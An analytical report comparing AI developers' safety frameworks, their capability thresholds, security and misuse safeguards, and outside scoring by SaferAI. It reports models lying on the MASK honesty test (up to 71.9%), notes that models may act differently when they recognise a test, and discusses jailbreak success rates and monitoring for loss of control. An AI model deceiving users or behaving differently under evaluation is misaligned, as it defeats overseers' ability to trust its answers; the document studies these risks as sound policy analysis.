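From August 2025 until June 2026, xAI's deployment criterion for biological and chemical misuse was "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries". The company had written the queries with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. This is a clear pass mark that anyone with the queries could test a model against, but the framework didn't include them, so outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

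The rate is an average, which can hide a serious weakness. On a test of 200 restricted questions, a model could answer nine and pass, even if all nine were about the same step in making a weapon. As AI Lab Watch pointed out, xAI also didn't specify whether the limit applied to jailbreak attempts or only to direct questions. A model that refuses 96% of direct questions might refuse far fewer jailbreak attempts. The limit didn't cover cyberattacks, for which xAI relied on its basic refusal policy.

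xAI's other pass mark, for loss of control, was "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public test with 1,000 questions, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Testers first ask the model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. The model counts as dishonest if it contradicts the belief it stated. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

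A model could therefore lie on 499 of the 1,000 questions and still pass. It wouldn't need to be honest on the other 501, because evasive answers don't count as lies. AI Lab Watch cited Grok 2, an earlier xAI model, which lied 63% of the time and was honest only 14% of the time.

AI Lab Watch's more important objection was that MASK has little to do with losing control of a model. It mostly tests whether a model will say something false because its instructions encourage it to. A model with dangerous goals could answer every question honestly, especially if it realised it was being tested. xAI acknowledged in the framework that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Meeting even a 1% limit would therefore have been weak evidence of safety, though it would have required much more honesty.

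### Two models that exceeded the limit

Six days after publishing the August framework, xAI reported in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that its new coding model had failed the honesty test, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway, arguing that the result didn't pose serious concerns because the company didn't expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. It also considered the model low-risk overall because it was less capable than Grok 4.

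AI Lab Watch noted that the pass mark had no exception for coding models or less capable ones. xAI therefore seems to have broken its own rule. It could have argued otherwise by citing another passage, under which the benefits of a release could "outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark", but it didn't make that argument or mention the pass mark in its model card.

In September 2025, xAI released Grok 4 Fast, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage, according to its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in its model catalogue, gives dishonesty rates of 47% with reasoning and 63% without it. The model passed only with reasoning, and the framework didn't specify which mode counted.

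These cases show that even a poor numerical limit can be useful. The honesty limit was lenient and measured the wrong thing, but anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and ask xAI for an explanation. If the framework had required only "appropriate" honesty, that explanation would have been enough to show compliance.

### Meta's pass marks and SaferAI's finding

Meta's 2026 framework also contains pass marks, which the company calls "illustrative". One uses BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse to provide information that could help with biological weapons. A model above the moderate level must give safe responses at least 80% of the time.

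Meta also requires safe responses 40% of the time "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical collection. This wording could mean that up to 60% of attacks may succeed, which would offer very little protection. It could also mean that the model must resist every attack in the collection for 40% of the questions. Under the second reading, if there were ten attacks with equal, independent chances of success, each could succeed only about 9% of the time (1 − 0.4^(1/10)).

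For loss of control, once a model can do certain things, such as reliably complete two-hour software tasks, Meta requires it to score "at least 40% on MASK" and "at most 50% on Agent Misalignment". Meta doesn't describe Agent Misalignment or explain how it scores MASK. If the MASK score is the share of answers that aren't lies, a model could lie 60% of the time and still pass, which is more than xAI allowed. If it is the share of honest answers, the requirement is considerably stricter.

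In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI found that no developer had set measurable pass marks for its safeguards. The numbers in xAI's August framework contradict this finding only if it means that no framework contained any number. SaferAI was looking for a rule that ties a measured level of risk to a measured level of safeguard effectiveness. xAI's limits were the same however capable the model was, and its honesty limit measured the model's behaviour more than the strength of any safeguard.

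Meta's later framework comes closer to a binding rule of this kind, because its BioTIER requirement applies only when a model is above the moderate level. But Meta calls the requirement an example and reserves the right to change the tests. SaferAI's conclusion about such rules therefore still seems right, at least for these two companies.

### Thresholds without numbers

xAI's current framework refers to "risk tiers" and "safety margins" but doesn't state what they are. This became a problem in August 2026, when xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported that the model was "below the FAIF safety thresholds" on dangerous biological and chemical knowledge. FAIF is xAI's abbreviation for the framework, and the card cites the June version, which contains no such thresholds. A fuller version may exist privately, since the EU Code allows companies to publish summaries in some cases. Without it,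 readers can't check the claim.

Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology with its safeguards off. xAI's February 2025 draft had suggested 15% as an example threshold for this test and gave 22.1% as the average score of expert virologists. The draft apparently meant scores with safeguards on, so the new result doesn't show that Grok 4.6 would have failed. The missing threshold still matters, because the model's score would be close to a limit of 70% but well below one of 95%.

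The card's results on biology, chemistry and honesty were much better than the old limits required. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in xAI's internal biology and chemistry tests. It was dishonest 1.9% of the time on a revised version of MASK, which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. These tests differ from the earlier ones, but xAI could probably have kept its old limits, or made them much stricter, without delaying the model. However, Grok 4.6 complied with 6.9% of the harmful or potentially harmful requests in xAI's own cybersecurity test. If xAI had extended its 1-in-20 limit to that test, it would have had to improve the safeguards before release.

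## G42, Naver and the signatories that published no framework

Seven of the twenty Seoul signatories have their headquarters outside North America and Europe. Only two of the seven, G42 and Naver, are known to have published a safety framework, and the two frameworks have little in common. G42 set out four levels of safeguards and listed controls for the first three. Naver gave exact rules for when to test its models but said little about what should happen after a test, and it dropped the testing rules in July 2026.

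### Who has published

| Signatory | Headquarters | Published framework |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Abu Dhabi | Yes, in February 2025 |
| Naver | South Korea | Yes, in June 2024, with a new version in July 2026 |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | None listed by December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Abu Dhabi | None as of early 2026 |
| Zhipu AI | China | None as of early 2026 |
| MiniMax | China | None as of early 2026 |
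| 01.AI | China | None as of early 2026 |

The last four entries come from Stelling and colleagues, who also named two Western companies, Mistral AI and Inflection AI, as having published no framework. Samsung's status is less certain because it appears neither among the twelve publishers METR listed in December 2025 nor among the non-publishers Stelling and colleagues named. These lists are most of a year old, so any of the five companies could have published a framework since.

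Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute were among the original sixteen signatories, so they missed the February 2025 deadline by at least a year. A company without a framework may still protect its models well, but outsiders have no promise to hold it to, not even one as vague as Amazon's "appropriate safeguards". The same is true of Alibaba and DeepSeek, two prominent Chinese developers that never signed the commitments and, according to Stelling and colleagues, had published no frameworks either.

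### G42's thresholds

G42 (2025), a technology group, announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February, shortly before the deadline. G42 says it wrote the text in collaboration with SaferAI and METR. Stelling and colleagues, who wrote their study at SaferAI, rated G42's security objectives above those of the eleven other developers they assessed. They disclosed SaferAI's role in the framework, and their rating may well be fair, but it isn't independent.

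G42's framework has two capability thresholds, one biological and one cyber. A model crosses the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon, or if it helps design new weapons that could do substantially more damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it automates powerful attacks that could cause critical damage. G42 must have Level 2 security and Level 2 misuse safeguards in place before a model reaches either threshold. It must restrict deployment if it can't achieve the misuse level, and pause further development of the model's capabilities if it can't achieve the security level.

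These commitments are firm, and their timing is stricter than in most frameworks, but they depend on G42 noticing that a model is close to a threshold. G42 starts with public tests such as WMDP-Bio for biology and Cybench for hacking, but it doesn't specify what score on any of them would be worrying. It also presumes that a model is safe if it scores lower than another company's model that evaluators have found to be clearly below the threshold. This is a reasonable way for a company behind the frontier to avoid repeating expensive tests. It works less well for a model that G42 has specialised in biology, which could do badly on general tests and still be dangerous.

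### G42's safeguards, level by level

| Level | Security safeguards | Misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; G42 may release the weights openly | Examples that "may be applied": model cards, channels for reporting incidents, security training |
| 2 | Access by role and from approved locations only, limits on access attempts, separate networks for the weights, internal and external red-teaming, simulated attacks | Real-time filters on prompts and answers, later review of all stored interactions, robustness tests, release to trusted users first |
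| 3 | Everything in Level 2, plus encryption, group approval for sensitive operations and access for verified users only | Real-time anomaly detection, encrypted data handling, red-teaming with subject experts, release to trusted users first |
| 4 | "To be defined" | "To be defined" |

Most of the Level 2 and Level 3 entries name specific measures. An auditor could confirm that G42 keeps the weights on a separate network, or that its filters check answers as well as prompts. G42 also sets an objective for each level, combining a list of controls with an outcome standard. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft does this consistently.

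G42's objectives and its lists of controls don't match very well. At Level 2, theft of the weights should be "highly unlikely", even by state-sponsored groups. This is far more ambitious than the SL2 security that Google DeepMind recommends for a model with comparable abilities. Yet the Level 2 list doesn't include encryption of the weights, which Amazon describes as routine for all its frontier models. G42 could install every control on the list and still be far from stopping such groups. G42 doesn't explain whether achieving a level means installing the controls or meeting the objective.

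The misuse objective at Level 2 is more realistic. Even a determined attacker should not be able to "reliably elicit" advice on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or use the model to automate powerful cyberattacks. As with Amazon's similar wording, how strict this is depends on the meaning of "reliably", and G42 gives no success rate.

G42's most precise requirement is in its Level 3 security list, which Stelling and colleagues reproduce. G42 promises "multi-party and quorum-based approval for high-sensitivity operations". It also promises to encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and to replace the encryption keys automatically on a regular schedule. All three are easy to check for. For example, if copying the weights counts as a high-sensitivity operation, G42 would clearly be in breach if one engineer could do it without a colleague's approval. The requirements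 would be more precise if G42 also specified how many people make a quorum and how often the keys change.

But nothing in the framework currently triggers this requirement, because both thresholds lead to Level 2. Once a model reaches one of them, G42 will revise the framework and define a more advanced threshold, which might require Level 3. So the present text would not require G42 to encrypt the weights of a model that could help a beginner build a biological weapon.

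### Where the fourth level stops short

Level 4 has objectives but no measures. G42 will define those measures when its models become capable enough to need Level 3. Writing the rules one level ahead is sensible, and better than OpenAI's approach to its Critical level. But no threshold yet determines when a model needs Level 3, so G42 has no fixed point at which it must start writing the Level 4 measures.

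The security objective for Level 4 also adds nothing to the one for Level 3. At Level 3, G42's security should resist concerted, state-supported attempts to steal the weights or "key algorithmic secrets". The Level 4 objective is the same but omits the algorithmic secrets, so read literally, it protects slightly less. G42's website labels Level 4 security "Maximum Fortress", but the list of measures for that level is empty. The misuse objective does get stronger, from resisting "sophisticated" jailbreak attempts at Level 3 to resisting concerted, state-supported ones at Level 4.

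G42's misuse levels apply only to products it deploys externally, and neither they nor its security levels address a model that acts against its developer's intentions. The framework therefore has no loss-of-control safeguards, though some of the security controls might help contain such a model. G42 says it may later add a threshold for autonomous operation.

G42 set itself a timetable, which is unusual. It planned to set up governance and basic security in the first six months, then expand its safeguards, red-teaming and monitoring over the following six. If the timetable began at publication, that work should have finished by February 2026. G42 also promised annual transparency reports, where readers could check whether the work was done.

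### Naver's rules for testing

Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine and develops the HyperCLOVA X models, published its *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* on 17 June 2024, less than a month after the Seoul summit. The framework divided the dangers of AI into loss of control, which it defined as severe disempowerment of the human species, and misuse, such as developing biochemical weapons.

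Naver aimed to evaluate its frontier systems for loss-of-control risk every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Anthropic's first policy contains the same two figures, but uses the sixfold figure as a safety buffer. An outsider with access to Naver's records could easily check whether it had run the evaluations each quarter.

The sixfold rule is hard to apply because Naver didn't specify a measure of performance. On a test scored out of 100%, a model that already gets 17% can't improve sixfold. Naver suggested the computing power used in training as an indicator, which would make the rule workable. But a model can become more dangerous without more computing power, for instance through better training data or new tools, and only the quarterly evaluation would catch that.

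What should happen after a worrying evaluation is much less clear. Naver set no threshold for loss of control and named no safeguard against it, so the framework specifies when to look for the danger but not what to do on finding it. For misuse, Naver sorted systems by whether they had a general or special purpose and by whether their need for safety guardrails was low or high:

- It would deploy a general-purpose system with a low need and monitor it afterwards.
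- It would withhold a general-purpose system with a high need until it had taken further safety measures.
- It would open a special-purpose system with a low need to authorised users only.
- It would not deploy a special-purpose system with a high need.

Naver's deployment decisions are clear enough, and the last one is strict, but the safeguards are vague. Naver promised "appropriate guardrails" and would deploy a system only if they had "proven effective in mitigating risks", but it gave no test of effectiveness. The sorting is also circular, since Naver must judge how much a system needs guardrails before it can use the framework to decide whether to add any. Apart from restricting access, the most concrete safeguards were three Korean datasets that Naver applied to its models. They deal with sensitive questions and social bias, so they would do little to stop someone who wanted help with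 a weapon.

### What Naver changed in 2026

Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, dated 7 July 2026, widened the scope from individual models to include the services built on them, according to Edaily, a South Korean news outlet.

| | June 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, mainly its own language models | AI services, which may combine several companies' models |
| When | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, at no fixed interval |
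| Main dangers | Loss of control; misuse, such as biochemical weapons | Harm to life and safety, economic harm, unjust discrimination |
| Safeguards | "appropriate guardrails"; restricted access for special uses | "safety measures suited to the service context" |
| Rule against deployment | Yes, for the highest-risk systems | None stated |

Naver has good reasons to assess services. The same model poses different risks in a shopping assistant and in a medical tool, and a company that uses other developers' models can't rely on reviews of its own models. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also shaped the new version of Naver's framework. Services in areas the Act treats as high-impact form a "special domain" and receive closer scrutiny.

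For severe risks, though, Naver's new framework is less precise than the old one in almost every respect. Naver removed the testing schedule, which was the easiest part to check, and the separate categories for biological weapons and loss of control. For the highest-risk group of services, it requires an impact assessment before launch and safety evaluations afterwards, but these measure danger rather than reduce it. The clearest remaining safeguard is a promise to give users easily recognisable notices when AI-generated content could pass for real and might mislead or harm them, which is useful against deepfakes but irrelevant to weapons.

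It is also doubtful that the 2026 text still meets Naver's Seoul commitment, in which signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Naver doesn't argue in the framework that its models aren't dangerous enough to need thresholds, though it could. The 2024 version at least required regular tests that might have supported that argument.

### Chinese guidance

None of the three Chinese signatories is known to have published a framework, but Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a similar Chinese document, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, in July 2025. It sorts models into three zones by risk. Green models need only routine monitoring, yellow models need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red models call for a halt to development, deployment or both.

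Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains its own models, and Concordia AI, an advisory organisation, wrote the text as guidance for developers in general, so it is closer to an industry standard than to G42's promises about its own models. Neither organisation signed the Seoul commitments, and the text does not bind Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI unless they adopt it.

### Does region explain precision?

Region does seem related to whether a company publishes at all. Ten of the thirteen signatories from North America and Europe appear on METR's list, compared with two of the seven from elsewhere. The two Abu Dhabi signatories differ, though, since G42 published a four-level framework and the Technology Innovation Institute published none. None of the three Chinese signatories has a known framework.

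Among companies that published a framework, region explains very little of the difference in scores. Stelling and colleagues scored G42 at 24% and Naver's 2024 text at 8% on safeguards and their monitoring, while the other ten developers ranged from 5% to 41% and averaged about 22%. Two companies are too few to rule out a regional effect, but the gap between them is far larger than any difference between regions.

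Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, combines an exact trigger with vague safeguards, as Naver does. If its models exceed 50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a public coding test, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy. But in the text METR excerpts, Magic mentions refusal training and output monitoring only as examples of safeguards against misuse that it "might employ".

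The framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, resembles the newer version of Naver's. It focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" and sets no thresholds for weapons or autonomy. Cohere considers a model safe to launch if tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions". A new model could therefore be much better at helping with weapons and still pass, as long as it did no worse on Cohere's tests.

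A company's business and advisers seem to explain its framework better than its location does. Naver and Cohere wrote their frameworks around the products their customers use, where bias or insecure code is a more immediate problem than a biological weapon. G42 wrote its framework with two organisations that specialise in catastrophic risk, and the framework has the thresholds and matching safeguards that such organisations recommend.

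## What each framework would require for the same dangerous model

Suppose nine developers each find that their new model, with its safeguards off, gives people with an undergraduate science degree serious help in making a known biological weapon that could kill thousands. Each developer wants to offer its model to the public through its own service and keep the weights private.

### The weapons model

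The table uses the latest known version of each framework. For Google DeepMind, this is version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which replaced version 3.0. Version 3.1 adds "Tracked Capability Levels", which sit below the existing Critical Capability Levels and cover harm that is significant but not severe. It also raises the recommended security for critical misuse levels from SL2 to "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, the new security level adds insider-risk teams, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries.

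| Developer and version | Threshold reached | Security safeguards due | Misuse safeguards due | What binds | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Known weapons, probably | ASL-3 controls, unnamed | Filters, vetted exemptions, red-teaming, bug bounties | The protections, but "specifics may change" | As robust as its first filters |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | High | Sixteen practices | OpenAI's choice, before external release | The security list and the misuse outcome | Set internally for each safeguard |
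| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Critical or tracked level | Security Level 2+, if critical | Google DeepMind's choice | A safety case, if critical | "Acceptable" remaining risk |
| Meta (April 2026) | High | "heightened access controls" | "sufficient mitigations" | The outcome | 80% safe answers, 40% under attack (illustrative) |
| xAI (June 2026) | None stated | Encryption, role-based access, transfer monitoring | Training, system prompts, filters | "appropriate measures" | None |
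| Amazon (undated) | Weapons help for non-experts | Unnamed additions to its baseline | Unnamed, with five examples | Some set of measures | No "reliable elicitation" |
| Microsoft (February 2026) | High, possibly critical | Protection from most cybercrime groups and insiders | Examples, such as refusals | The outcomes | A second rating of medium or low |
| G42 (February 2025) | Biological, probably | Separate network, access limits, simulated attacks | Filters on prompts and answers, staged release | Level 2 for both | Attackers cannot "reliably elicit" advice |
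| Naver, 2.0 (July 2026) | None for weapons | None named | Measures "suited to the service context" | A general promise | None |

The signatories that have published no framework have made no promise that would fill a row.

### Whether the model crosses each threshold

The companies might disagree about whether this model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's threshold is meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, while Anthropic's describes help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. A model that could guide someone through the laboratory work but not through releasing the agent would cross OpenAI's threshold but might not cross Anthropic's.

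G42's threshold, as excerpted by METR, concerns people with "only introductory biology experience". A physics graduate may fit that description, but a biology graduate has more training. If the model helped only people with a biology degree, G42 could argue that the model was below the threshold and did not yet need Level 2 safeguards.

Under Microsoft's framework, the model might cross both the high and critical thresholds. In the 2025 text that METR excerpted, a model rates high if it gives meaningful help to a "medium-skilled actor", such as someone with a STEM education, and critical if it "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled actor. People with basic training could arguably belong to either group. The rating affects whether Microsoft expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and bandwidth limits, which it mentions only at the critical level.

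Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the attackers' resources instead of their education. It also has to decide whether the expected harm is "significant" or "severe", and the GovAI reviewer notes that the framework doesn't explain how the two differ in practice. The harm from a weapon that could kill thousands seems severe by any ordinary standard. If Google DeepMind called the harm "significant" instead, it would still have to assess the remaining risk but would not need a safety case.

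### What an outsider could check

Only Anthropic and G42 commit to specific kinds of misuse safeguard for this model. A customer could send prohibited requests to either company's service and see whether a filter blocked them. G42's wording is more definite because it covers both prompts and answers. The other seven give examples, promise an outcome or use general terms. If one of them released the model without any filter, an outsider could not show from that alone that it had broken its framework.

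The security requirements are more precise, but it is harder for outsiders to see whether a developer meets them. An auditor could confirm many of OpenAI's sixteen security practices, such as having several people approve changes to critical infrastructure. Outsiders can check one practice themselves, because it requires OpenAI to periodically publish a summary of findings and key metrics from its security audits.

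An auditor could also check for the insider-risk teams and background checks in Security Level 2+. But Google DeepMind can fall short of the recommended level if it judges its security adequate for other reasons, such as matching what other developers apply to similar models. Weak security across the industry could therefore justify weak security at Google DeepMind.

The pass marks depend most on the companies' own judgement. Suppose independent testers find that 10% of jailbreak attempts obtain useful weapons advice from the safeguarded model. None of the nine frameworks would clearly forbid the release:

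- **Amazon and G42** would have to decide whether one success in ten is "reliable". If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰).
- **Anthropic** would need to know how its original filters performed against comparable attacks.
- **OpenAI** would compare the result with a threshold that outsiders may never see.
- **Microsoft** would have to decide whether the model still gave meaningful help to people with a science education.
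- **Google DeepMind** would have to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable.
- **Meta** would pass its illustrative test if the test counts individual attacks, since 90% of them failed. If a model must resist every attack in a set of ten, it would do so on only about 35% of questions (0.9¹⁰) and fail the 40% requirement.
- **xAI and Naver** have no figure to compare with the result.

xAI's old limit of 1 answer in 20 restricted queries would have ruled this model out, provided it applied to jailbreak attempts.

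### Similar wording, different requirements

Microsoft and Meta both allow release once safeguards have reduced the risk to a middle rating, which Microsoft calls medium and Meta calls moderate, but the two ratings permit different things. Suppose the safeguarded model refuses to help beginners but still gives some useful advice to virologists. Microsoft's medium rating allows some help for an expert with a doctorate who is developing a known weapon, so Microsoft could release the model. Meta's threat scenarios include skilled groups producing high-impact weapons. If the advice could be a material factor in such a group's success, the model would still be above moderate and Meta would have to strengthen its safeguards.

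OpenAI and Google DeepMind both let a competitor's behaviour influence their own safeguards. OpenAI must announce any relaxation and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind reasons that if similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards, the risk its own release adds is "likely low". It attaches neither of OpenAI's conditions, so it could match a careless competitor's safeguards without saying so.

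OpenAI's two frameworks also differ. The weapons model would reach the second tier of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a tier that OpenAI defines in almost the same words as the High threshold. That framework would require "appropriate" safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Only the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, would require the sixteen security practices.

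Before release, only the company's own staff and contractors would use the model. OpenAI's misuse requirement begins with external deployment. Google DeepMind likewise requires acceptable misuse safeguards "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". An employee who wanted to build a weapon might therefore face no filter at either company, although security controls could limit who had access to the model.

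### A model that automates most AI research

Now suppose that the model is no help with weapons but can do 60% of the research work at an AI company. Six of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 covered automated AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and the coding start-up Magic.

It matters a great deal whether a threshold requires a model to automate most research or all of it. As a rough upper estimate, if the automated 60% took no time and the remaining 40% took as long as before, research would go 2.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.4). That is more than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold but well short of the fivefold speed-up that OpenAI gives as one sign of the Critical level. A fivefold speed-up would require the model to automate 80% of the work.

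The effect would probably be smaller, because experiments need computing power as well as researchers. Anthropic warns that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares progress with 2024, while Anthropic compares it with both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The 60% figure alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the model crosses either threshold.

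| Developer | Is the model above a threshold? | What the framework provides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, if progress doubles and looks likely to accelerate further | Named measures (central logs, Risk Reports) and a research aim ("moonshot" security) |
| OpenAI | High, almost certainly; Critical is unclear | Sixteen security practices at High; a promise to stop at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Probably, for accelerating research | A recommended security level and a safety case |
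| Microsoft | High for autonomy, at least | Security and risk outcomes; a promise to stop if it can't reduce the risk |
| Meta | Unclear; depends on whether Meta can still evaluate and monitor it | Illustrative honesty tests, research, and a condition on continuing if the risk is critical |
| Amazon | Probably not, because the threshold is full automation | Baseline security only |
| xAI | None stated | "appropriate measures" |
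| G42 and Naver | None | Nothing specific to this ability |

OpenAI's requirements change the most between its two thresholds, because High requires only protection against theft while Critical requires a halt. OpenAI's announcement about Astra concerned cyberattacks, so the safeguards it described would not clearly be the ones needed to lift the halt.

In practice, OpenAI would do more than its framework requires. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI had made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as Sol. Classifiers examine the model's internal activity for every token (a small piece of text) it processes. This specific measure would presumably cover the research model, but OpenAI introduced it outside the Preparedness Framework. Full safety cases for training runs are still a research aim, which OpenAI describes as "an aspirational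 north star".

Anthropic names measures that would help people notice sabotage, but it doesn't promise a level of security for its threshold on automating research. Its commitment to maintain ASL-3 protections appears in the row on known weapons. On a strict reading, that commitment wouldn't cover a model that could automate research but not help with weapons. The gap may never matter, because a model that good at research would probably also have extensive knowledge of biology.

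Anthropic's framework requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater research-automation risks than any it has publicly analysed. An outsider could check the publication date, but would also need to know when Anthropic made that determination to tell whether it met the deadline.

Google DeepMind would probably recommend SL3 for the research model, since the GovAI review mentions no change to version 3.0's levels for AI research. It could again decide that other security was adequate. It must judge the remaining risk acceptable before external deployment or "high-risk internal deployment", but not before further training or other development.

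Microsoft's framework does not make clear whether its second rating measures the remaining risk or the model's abilities, and the answer determines whether Microsoft could deploy the model.

Amazon's threshold would leave this model under ordinary security, even if the company's research were moving more than twice as fast. Raising the automated share to 95% might not change that, because people would still do the other 5%.

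## What outside reviewers concluded

The most detailed outside review of safety frameworks is the SaferAI study by Stelling and colleagues, which first appeared in December 2025. It covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks under the Seoul commitments. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Other reviewers broadly agree about which companies lead but disagree about some in the middle, especially Google DeepMind and Meta.

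### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored every company on every criterion, 780 scores in all, and published their reasons for each. They call the criteria an aspirational benchmark. The highest score any AI company achieved was 34%, which is low by the standards they would expect of a nuclear operator.

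A company scores 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject and 10% if it barely does. Limited information scores 25%, and a structured approach with important gaps scores 50%. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. Discretionary wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will", although on some criteria a company can make up for a weak promise by letting outsiders audit its practices.

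The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. By the study's weights, only about a sixth of the overall score depends on the safeguards a company describes and the standards it sets for them. The two criteria on how precisely a company defines its security and misuse measures make up about 5% of the score. Much of the rest covers matters such as board committees, auditors and whistleblower protection, so a company could rank well overall with vague safeguards.

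### The scores for safeguards

The table shows only the scores related to safeguards. The "measures" columns cover what a company says it will do and its evidence that this will be enough. The "standard" columns cover what the company says the safeguards must achieve. All figures are percentages.

| Company | Overall | Security: measures | Security: standard | Misuse: measures | Misuse: standard | Loss of control: measures | Loss of control: standard |
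|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 14 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 40 | 5 | 40 | 43 | 30 | 50 |
| G42 | 24 | 34 | 45 | 30 | 25 | 2 | 0 |
| Meta | 21 | 10 | 38 | 25 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 25 | 63 | 40 | 25 | 22 | 25 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 49 | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Amazon | 18 | 74 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| xAI | 16 | 0 | 13 | 19 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| NVIDIA | 16 | 30 | 13 | 19 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
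| Magic | 11 | 6 | 25 | 15 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Naver | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohere | 8 | 19 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Amazon's 74% for security measures is the highest figure in the table. It combines 90% for precise definitions with 50% for evidence that the controls are sufficient. The 50% is arguably generous, because it rests on formal verification of individual components. xAI scored 0% because it promised only "appropriate" security standards in its August 2025 text. It has since named several controls and would presumably score higher now.

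Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies specify security measures more precisely than misuse measures, citing the best score in each category, 74% for security and 40% for misuse. This is true of Amazon and Microsoft but not of the group as a whole, whose twelve companies average about 27% on security and 25% on misuse. Five companies score higher on security, five score higher on misuse, and Anthropic and OpenAI each score the same on both.

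The misuse scores also hide a difference between binding and optional lists. Anthropic, OpenAI, G42 and Google DeepMind each received 50% for how precisely they define their misuse measures. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's lists are optional, as the study notes, while Anthropic's Version 2.2, which SaferAI scored, required the measures on its list for lower-risk models. Under the study's rule about discretionary wording, Anthropic should probably have scored higher than OpenAI and Google DeepMind on this criterion. The scale has no mark between 50% and 75%, so it may have been too coarse to separate them.

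For loss of control, the median score for measures is 6%, and the highest, OpenAI's, is 30%. SaferAI gives credit for credible plans for showing that an advanced model is safe, evidence that the methods would work, and a clear statement of the assumptions behind them. A company could therefore name a concrete control, such as logs that nobody can edit, and still score poorly. The low scores also reflect how little anyone has written about whether such controls would be enough, though the criteria do seem harsh on companies with practical controls.

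### Why measures and standards get separate scores

SaferAI wants a framework to state how effective safeguards must be at each level of risk and to describe the measures that will achieve this. Scoring the two separately shows which one a company has left out.

Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI's security safeguards at 40% for measures and 5% for the standard, because OpenAI listed many security practices for High models but didn't say what level of protection they had to provide. Meta had the opposite gap, with 10% for measures and 38% for the standard. Each standard score is the average of two marks, one for a standard in words and one for a standard in numbers. OpenAI received 10% for words and Meta 75%, while both received 0% for numbers. Google DeepMind has the highest combined score, 63%, mainly because it received partial credit on numbers for using RAND security levels.

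Across the twelve companies, the two security scores are only weakly correlated, at about 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between the two misuse scores is about 0.75. These figures are rough because there are so few companies, but they suggest that a single security score would have hidden large differences between the two.

However, the line between a measure and a standard is not always clear. One of the passages behind Meta's 75% score limits access to critical models to "a small number of experts". This is closer to a measure, since it specifies who may access the weights but not which attackers the protection must stop. Meta's 2026 framework no longer includes that detail, so the score may not apply to the current text.

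No company scored above 10% for setting a numerical standard on misuse. Stelling and colleagues give a jailbreak success rate below 1% as an example of such a standard. xAI scored 0% despite its 1-in-20 limit, while OpenAI scored 10% without giving any figure. xAI also scored only 10% for numerical risk thresholds, so it got very little credit for one of the few definite numbers in any framework.

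### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best-scoring framework for each criterion. This score, which they call the "peer ceiling", is 54%, three times the median. It partly addresses the objection that nuclear power is an unfair comparison, because everything that counts towards the ceiling already appears in some AI company's framework.

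On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the group of leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) scored highest. For example, NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills, and G42 has a management committee for AI risk. One explanation in the study is that companies with weaker models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

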